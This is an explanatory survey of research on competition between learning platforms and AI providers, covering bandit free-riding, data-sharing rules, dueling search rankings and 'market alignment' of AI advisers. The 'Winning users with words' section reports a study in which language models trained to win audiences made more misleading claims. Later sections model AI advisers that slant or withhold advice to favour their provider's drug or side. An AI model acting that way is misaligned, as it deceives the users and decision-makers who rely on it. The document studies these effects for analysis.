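Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the global optimum cannot be reached in a more general version of this problem, where the user chooses between a safe and a risky option over unlimited time and learns about the risky one gradually. They first show that two platforms offering the same algorithm are in equilibrium exactly when users who each chose their own algorithm, and saw everyone's results, would be in equilibrium if they all chose that one. Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris analysed such a game in 1999. In its symmetric equilibrium, users always take the risky option when it looks promising enough, never when it looks poor, and part of the time in between, whereas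 a cooperating group would switch from one option to the other at a single threshold.

When users value the future as much as the present and platforms also receive some outside information, every symmetric equilibrium gives the same benefit, strictly between the single-user and global optima (Theorem 4). When users discount the future and platforms receive no outside information, the benefit is again unique and below the global optimum, but it may equal the single-user optimum, as it does in the example (Theorem 5).

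If other people's data never make an algorithm worse for its user, no symmetric equilibrium gives users less than the single-user optimum (Theorem 7). If one did, a platform could win a user by switching to the algorithm that is best for someone alone, since other people's data could not lower its value.

The free-riding result depends on how much users' or platforms' behaviour can respond to the past. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, study users whose choices may depend on the whole history, not just on how good the risky option currently looks. These users can threaten to stop experimenting if anyone shirks. When results arrive as a continuous noisy stream, this threat is enough to support fully efficient experimentation. Even in the worst equilibrium, the average user gets as much as someone experimenting alone, which agrees with the floor in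 Theorem 7.

The platforms in the model of Jagadeesan and colleagues can't make such threats, because their algorithms respond only to current beliefs. Real platforms could in principle, but they would have to notice when a rival stopped experimenting. Hörner and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Hoelzemann and Klein, in which subjects didn't follow the efficient equilibrium and tended to take turns experimenting.

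The same effect can mislead a company that tests two recommenders against each other. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) finds that if both learn from the combined results, one can free-ride on the other's experiments. The recommender that experiments less may then look better than it would on its own.

### Should rivals have to share?

In July 2026 the European Union ordered Google to share anonymised search data with competitors, starting by January 2027 (AP, *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android*, 2026). Google objects that unfamiliar companies would see people's private searches without adequate protection. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that rival search engines and AI chatbots will get daily records and five years of access at prices based on cost.

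In the restaurant example, the effect of such a rule depends on whether the data already exist. Suppose platform 1 knows from past customers whether the new restaurant is good and uses this advantage to keep its users at 1.1. If platform 2 gets the same data, it can offer 1.4 and platform 1 has to match it, so users gain from sharing, as its supporters hope.

The case is different when platform 1 still has to run the experiment. If it uses 0.08, moving to a greedy platform with access to platform 1's data raises a user's benefit from 1.102 to about 1.106. If it uses 0.29, the same move raises the benefit from 1.164 to 1.191. A rival gains more by leaving the experiments to platform 1 when platform 1 experiments more.

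In the setting of Theorem 4, data sharing is better for users than the worst equilibrium with separate data, but worse than the best one. Jagadeesan and colleagues infer that a regulator would do better to leave the data separate and steer the market towards its best equilibrium. This is a little unfair to data sharing, because they don't describe how a regulator could steer the market. A regulator who expects the worst equilibrium without sharing has a good reason to require sharing.

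Firms may also agree to share data. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, study firms that compete on prediction accuracy, where a firm's profit is its market share times its accuracy. They prove that if no firm has all the data, some exchange leaves every firm better off.

One of the study's contracts keeps the firms' relative market shares constant. Suppose two firms have accuracies of 0.6 and 0.3, and shares of two thirds and one third. With both firms' data, the larger would reach 0.8. The contract gives the smaller just enough data to reach 0.4, so the shares stay the same and both firms' profits rise by a third. Customers of both firms get better predictions, but the smaller firm is still half as accurate as the larger. In tests on data from a hotel recommender, the gains were largest when the prediction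 task was hard or the firms started with similar amounts of data. The firms in this study already own their data, so the problem of who will experiment doesn't arise.

Tong and Manea (2026), in *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries*, study products such as robots that improve with use. Two firms decide how many units to deploy, and the units generate data. When the price of their output is fixed, pooling the data raises total welfare, but each firm deploys too few units because it ignores how its data benefit the other. When the firms also compete to sell their output, pooling makes both more productive and lowers the price, so they may prefer not to share. Tong and Manea consider blanket sharing requirements misplaced for this reason. However, the lower price benefits buyers, so the firms' reluctance is not by itself a reason to let them refuse.

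### Users who differ, and users who move

In the example, all ten users like the same food and stay on one platform. Recent work relaxes both assumptions.

Two platforms can both keep some users if users differ in how much they care about a platform's size. In *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025), those who value a large user base tend to choose the larger platform, and the others tend to choose the higher-quality one.

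Splitting users between platforms can do harm if each platform learns only about the people who choose it. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) assumes that users sometimes pick a platform out of habit and otherwise pick the one that predicts best for them. If habit decides at least half the time, a platform can learn to predict perfectly for its own users and arbitrarily badly for everyone else, even though some model would predict well for everyone. The platform can't correct this because it gets no data from the people it serves badly.

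Narang and colleagues find that a platform can escape by querying its rivals' models and learning from the answers. This works if the platform queries a market leader known to be good, or if most of its rivals perform well across the whole population. Such querying is a form of data sharing that needs no regulator. The platforms in the study follow a fixed learning rule and don't choose their algorithms to win users, so the result doesn't contradict the floor in Theorem 3.

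Differences between firms' algorithms can also help users. *A Market for Accuracy* (2025) counts a user as well served if at least one firm predicts correctly for them, so firms can specialise in different users without lowering welfare. In the paper's experiments, welfare reached its maximum with only a few firms, after each had updated its model once.

Jagadeesan and colleagues argue informally that letting users switch platforms leaves the symmetric equilibria unchanged when the data are shared, provided the platforms can offer any mixture of the available algorithms. They leave the case of separate data to future work, because a user who switches builds up a private record that no platform has.

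*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies users with such records. Each user has a software agent that compares recommendations from several platforms each round and remembers which platforms exaggerated. The agent learns only about the recommendation its user accepts, so checking more platforms takes more rounds. Suppose a user's original platform is worth 0.5 a round, one new platform is worth 1, eight others are worth nothing, and all ten claim to be perfect. Over the first five rounds the user averages at most 0.3 a round, less than the 0.5 from staying with the original platform.

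With enough rounds, the comparison benefits users, provided the platforms' exaggerations stay fairly steady and the better recommendations are worth finding. In tests based on Amazon data, the agents' records helped correct exaggerated claims, but on average users still did worse than on their original platform.

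## How the user judges and what the sellers want

Two platforms give a single user the best algorithm if the user joins the one with the higher expected benefit and the platforms care only about winning the user. Both conditions are demanding, because people often judge a service by its latest answer or by how well it advertises, and the company behind it may also care about what users do with the answers.

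### Judging one search at a time

Suppose a user types the same query into two search engines and uses whichever one lists the wanted page higher, no matter by how much. Immorlica, Kalai and colleagues (2011) call this kind of contest a duel in *Dueling Algorithms*.

Dehghani, HajiAghayi and colleagues (2016), in *Price of Competition and Dueling Games*, give an example with three pages. Both engines know that the user wants page 1 with probability 0.35, page 2 with probability 0.33 and page 3 with probability 0.32. Listing the pages in that order puts the wanted page at an average position of

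0.35 × 1 + 0.33 × 2 + 0.32 × 3 = 1.97,

and no other order does better. A rival that lists them as 2-3-1 has a worse average, 2.02. But pages 2 and 3 each stand one place higher on its list, so it wins whenever the user wants either of them, which is 65% of the time.

The rival's order can be beaten too. Moving its first page to the bottom moves each of the other two up one place, and the same change beats any of the six possible orders.

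| Order | Average position of the wanted page | Order that beats it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | 1.97 | 2-3-1 | 65% |
| 1-3-2 | 1.98 | 3-2-1 | 65% |
| 2-1-3 | 1.99 | 1-3-2 | 67% |
| 3-1-2 | 2.01 | 1-2-3 | 68% |
| 2-3-1 | 2.02 | 3-1-2 | 67% |
| 3-2-1 | 2.03 | 2-1-3 | 68% |

The trick works whenever the user wants the top page less than half the time. If the user is equally likely to want any of ten pages, it wins 90% of searches.

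No fixed order is an equilibrium here, so the engines choose their orders at random. Each puts page 1 first 36.6% of the time, page 2 first 32.8% and page 3 first 30.7%, and puts each page last as often as first. Every page therefore has an average position of 2, as it would if the list were shuffled. The engines know which pages are popular, but competition stops them from using that knowledge for the user's benefit. If the user compared the engines' average positions and then stayed with one engine, both would list the pages as 1-2-3.

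A user who reads both lists side by side is better off. The engines randomise independently, so their lists often differ, and the better of the two positions averages about 1.56. If both engines used the best order, the second list would add nothing and the average would stay at 1.97. Immorlica and colleagues leave open whether a second engine helps in this way in general.

They also ask how badly the standard solutions to other problems can do in a duel. The table gives the share of contests a well-prepared rival can win in the worst case, counting a tie as half a win.

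| Task | Standard solution | Rival's share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking n pages | Most likely page first | 1 − 1/n |
| Choosing a route when traffic is uncertain | Shortest average time | Up to 100% |
| Hiring one of several candidates, deciding on each at the interview | The "secretary" rule | Between 51% and 82% |
| Compressing a file | Huffman coding | Between 67% and 75% |
| Finding an item in a sorted list | Binary search | 62.5% |

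The route problem shows that the option that wins most often can serve the user worse. One road always takes 30 minutes. Another takes 29 minutes on 99 days out of 100 and four hours on the other day. The second road is faster on 99% of days, but the first is better for a driver who cares about average travel time.

Dehghani and colleagues bound how much a user can lose by reading only one list of ranked results. If the value of a result falls linearly with its position and there are at least ten pages, any equilibrium ranking keeps at least 61.2% of the value of the best order. They also show that an equilibrium ranking can keep only 83.3%, so the true worst case lies between the two figures. If a lower position instead adds a cost, the user's cost is at most three times the lowest possible. If value can fall with position in any way, for example because the user never looks past the third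 result, the guarantee for rankings drops to 25%, and there is no guarantee for compression or binary search.

How the engines earn money also matters. Dehghani and colleagues describe a model by Kempe and Lucier in which a user is satisfied if a suitable page appears near the top. If the engines earn money only from satisfied users, competition achieves at least half of the best possible result. If they earn money from everyone who visits, and each further improvement attracts fewer new users than the last, the loss relative to the best result can grow with the number of pages.

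### Users who visit once

Search engines in a duel have all the information they need before the user arrives. When platforms still have to learn, users who judge each visit separately cause a different problem. In the model of Aridor and colleagues, each user comes only once and knows both firms' algorithms and their own place in the queue, but not what earlier users chose.

In the two-restaurant example, firm 1 is greedy and recommends the old restaurant, worth 0.5 a meal. Firm 2 would send its first user to the new one, worth 0.4 on average, and everyone after that to whichever is better. The first user therefore picks firm 1. Firm 2 learns nothing, so every later user faces the same choice and also picks firm 1. Firm 2's second user would have expected 0.7, but firm 2 never gets a first user to learn from. Aridor and colleagues call this "sudden death", and it is why both firms are greedy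 in their only equilibrium.

A few careless users can change this. Suppose one user in ten picks a firm by tossing a coin, so firm 2 gets each user with a probability of at least 5%. The user in position t expects

0.7 − 0.3 × 0.95ᵗ⁻¹

from firm 2, because 0.95ᵗ⁻¹ is the chance that nobody has yet gone there. This passes 0.5 at the ninth user, and from then on everyone who isn't tossing a coin chooses firm 2. Aridor and colleagues prove a general version. If one algorithm learns much faster than the other, then after an initial period it wins every user who doesn't choose at random.

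But Aridor and colleagues also show that a firm can beat an experimenting algorithm by copying it and mixing in a few greedy recommendations. In the example, a firm that follows firm 2's plan but recommends the old restaurant one time in ten until it has tried the new one offers the first user 0.41 instead of 0.40. That wins the first user who compares, and the data from that user help to win the next. The copy learns more slowly but still takes the market. When firms can make such small changes, the only possible equilibrium in fixed algorithms is for them to be greedy. Even that equilibrium can disappear over a long enough period, because a greedy firm may learn so little that a good algorithm overtakes it. A good algorithm wins reliably only if the firms choose among a few clearly different methods. Aridor and colleagues consider this fairly realistic, since firms find even standard methods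 hard to put into practice.

Aridor and colleagues also consider users whose choices shift gradually as one firm gets better, much like buyers with private tastes. The better algorithm then attracts only slightly more than half of the users, but a much smaller advantage in learning is enough to win that share. The paper concludes that moderate competition encourages experimentation more than either extreme. At one extreme, where every user chooses at random, a firm gains nothing by improving.

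In the simulations, users judge each firm by its average result over its last 100 users. Each firm must learn which of ten options succeeds most often, and it serves some users of its own before the competition starts. The table gives the share of 2,000 users won by a firm that uses Thompson sampling, which experiments, when it competes against a greedy firm.

| Success rates of the ten options | 20 users each beforehand | 250 users each | 500 users each |
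|---|---|---|---|
| Many very high or very low | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| Spread evenly from 25% to 75% | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| One at 70%, the rest at 50% | 68% | 62% | 65% |

In the first two rows, experimenting hurts a firm's early results, and after only 20 users its reputation hasn't recovered. Games of this kind end quickly. In the top left cell, the last user to switch firms arrived after 68 users on average, and in at least half of the runs nobody switched. In the third row, the firm that experiments wins even after a short preparation, so the greedy algorithm is not always the best choice when users have no prior knowledge.

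Users who chose at random also raised Thompson sampling's market share in the simulations, but only slowly. Without them, when many success rates were very high or very low and there were 20 users before the game began, Thompson sampling won about 30% of the market whether the game lasted 2,000 or 10,000 users. When one user in ten chose at random, its share was 43% after 2,000 users, 66% after 5,000 and 76% after 10,000.

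### Winning users with words

Restaurant visitors find out how good the meal is, but a shopper reading a sales pitch often has only the seller's words to judge by. In the price game, a false claim that makes a good seem worth 10 more wins the buyer just as a price cut of 10 would, and the seller loses nothing unless someone finds out.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when language models are trained to win over an audience. They used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling electronics, campaigning for a candidate and posting about the news. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, commented and each chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority chose. The table shows a second version of the training, in which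 the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

The trained model then competed against its untrained version on new material, while GPT-4o checked each message against the source for false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Share of choices won by the trained version | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
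| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised a death toll in a news story from at least 78 to 80. El and Zou also found more populist campaign messages and more posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour.

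The abstract reports these effects as large percentage increases, but most start from a small base. In sales, Llama made about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The abstract also pairs a 6.3-point gain in sales from one training method with a 14% rise in misleading pitches from the other. Llama's posts about the news became more accurate while winning more readers, so winning and honesty don't always conflict.

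The gains carried over to real people in the one test El and Zou ran. Participants compared pitches Llama wrote before and after training and preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases. But nobody received a product, so the test can't show whether buyers would have regretted the choice.

In the table, a trained model competes against an untrained one. El and Zou also set the two versions of the training against each other, and neither won more than 53.6% of the choices in any task. If both sellers trained their models in the same way, neither would have an advantage, and the buyer would still face the extra false claims. A price cut costs the seller money, and a penalty for deception would make false claims cost something too. American law already prohibits deceptive sales practices, and El and Zou note that claims like the one about silicone could break it.

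### Sellers who care what the user does

So far, the sellers have wanted only to win the user. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina and colleagues drop this assumption. Their AI providers benefit from the user's decisions even when the user relies on a competitor's model. Collina and colleagues ask whether competition can still give the user advice as good as that of an AI that fully shares the user's aims.

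They illustrate the idea with a doctor who asks an AI which drug to prescribe. Suppose half of the patients need drug A and half need drug B. The right drug is worth 0.8 to a patient and the wrong one 0.7, and the doctor can't tell which drug a patient needs without help. Company 1 makes both drug A and an AI. It cares about patients exactly as the doctor does but gains an extra 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribes A. Company 2 has the same interest in drug B.

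If company 1 has no competitor, its AI recommends A to everyone. The doctor then learns nothing from the advice, has no reason to prefer B, and follows it. Patients gain 0.75 on average, and company 1 gets 0.95. The table shows what happens if its AI instead recommends B to some of the patients who need it.

| Patients who need B but get A | Average benefit to patients | Company 1 | Company 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
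| All | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Half | 0.775 | 0.925 | 0.825 |
| None | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Company 2 enters, and the doctor picks one of the two AIs after a trial. If company 1's AI always recommends A, company 2 can win the doctor with an AI that makes slightly fewer mistakes, all in favour of B, and raise its payoff from 0.75 to almost 0.95. Company 1 can respond with an AI that makes even fewer mistakes. This continues until neither AI makes any, much as two sellers undercut each other until the price falls to cost.

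### The condition and the guarantee

This works because the companies' interests cancel out. The average of their two aims is the patient's benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor prescribes, and a constant doesn't affect any decision. Collina and colleagues call the general condition market alignment. Let u(a, y) be what the user gains from action a when the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be what provider i gains, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition requires weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant k such that

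|w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + k − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. The number ε is the largest error left by the best mix. In the example it is zero, with weights of one half each and k = −0.1. The weights needn't be equal. If company 2 gained only 0.1 from its own drug, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 would make the interests cancel.

As in the platform game, the providers commit first, and the user then uses only the model with the highest expected benefit. Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium in fixed choices, the user gets at least the benefit of a perfectly aligned AI minus 2ε.

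To see why, suppose the user got less than that. Any provider could then switch to the advice a perfectly aligned AI would give, and the user would choose it. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so the weighted total of the providers' payoffs is at least as high now as it would be under the ideal advice. That total equals the user's benefit plus a constant, to within ε. This error can occur under both the current and the ideal advice, so the user is at most 2ε worse off now than under the ideal advice, which contradicts the assumption.

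The proof, like the one for the single user and two platforms, assumes that the user can judge expected benefit correctly. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and the customers in El and Zou's experiment would not have met it.

Providers also have to take their rivals into account. In another of the paper's examples, a judge consults two AIs, one built to favour the prosecution and one to favour the defence. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gains 2 from a correct verdict and 1 from a wrong one. The judge's gain equals the sum of the two providers' gains, so their interests are as well balanced as the drug companies'. But if each provider designs its AI as though the judge had no other adviser, the prosecution's AI reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence's AI groups half of the guilty cases with the innocent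 ones, so that the judge acquits the whole group. The judge then gains 5/3 on average, the same as from convicting everyone without advice, compared with 2 under full information.

### Do real aims mix this way?

Collina and colleagues tested the condition on 1,000 moral scenarios. GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to answer as an ordinary person, stood in for the user, and 100 reworded versions of the prompt stood in for imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted mix of the 100 had an average squared error about 52% lower than the best single AI. For film ratings, measured against the average ratings of real viewers, the error was about 71% lower. The plain average did worse than the best single AI on films, so the weights matter. In survey data, mixes of nine language models' opinions also matched individual Americans better than any one model did.

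These results support the idea that a mix can be closer to a user than any of its parts. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, because the tests measure an average while the theorem limits the error on each possible outcome. Rewording a prompt also produces scattered errors that tend to cancel, whereas a bias shared by all the companies would not.

Suppose each AI's aims equal the user's plus independent random errors, and there are ten possible actions and ten possible states. Under the paper's formula, the user needs 415 AIs to be 95% sure that ε is at most 0.1, and the guarantee still allows a loss of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the formula covers the worst case.

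Collina and colleagues simulated the selection game in small markets with up to six AIs. In some markets, the AIs had invented aims. In others, they had the tastes of fans of one film genre, while the user had the tastes of the average viewer. Each AI started with the advice its provider would give as a monopolist. The providers then took turns changing their advice whenever this would both win the user and improve their own payoff. The user's benefit was generally above the guaranteed level and never below it, though it sometimes only just reached it. In about a quarter of the film markets, the user was better off than in the worst equilibrium. Going from one AI to two brought a significant gain in most cases, and users generally did better the smaller ε was.

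All of this concerns one user, or many with identical aims. A follow-up by Collina and colleagues, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, covers users who want different things. One of its conditions reverses the roles in the mixture, so that each provider in a group must have aims close to a weighted mix of the users' aims. Every user must also have some weight in the mix of at least one of those providers.

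### When the sellers want the same thing

If both AI companies in the medical example gain 0.2 from drug A, no weighting can cancel the bias. The best constant leaves an error of 0.1, so the theorem guarantees the doctor only 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The doctor actually gets 0.75, because advice that always names the same drug is no worse than no advice. Both AIs recommending A to everyone is an equilibrium, because a company that won the doctor by giving better advice would get 0.90 instead of 0.95. The second seller therefore brings no improvement.

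A smaller bias can be harmless. If company 2 gains only 0.05 from drug A, honest advice is worth 0.825 to it, more than the 0.80 it gets when everyone receives A. It therefore offers honest advice, the doctor chooses it, and patients get 0.8, although the theorem guarantees only 0.75.

How the sellers earn their money also matters. Suppose A's manufacturer pays each company 0.2 for every prescription that the company's own AI brings about, and the companies care only about this income. If both AIs recommend A to everyone, each company has an even chance of being chosen by the doctor and earns 0.10 per patient on average. A company whose AI recommends B to one in ten of the patients who need it is certain to be chosen and earns 0.19. Its rival can then offer slightly better advice, and so on until both AIs give honest advice. The bias is the same as before, but each company now has a reason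 to outbid the other because it loses its income if it loses the doctor.
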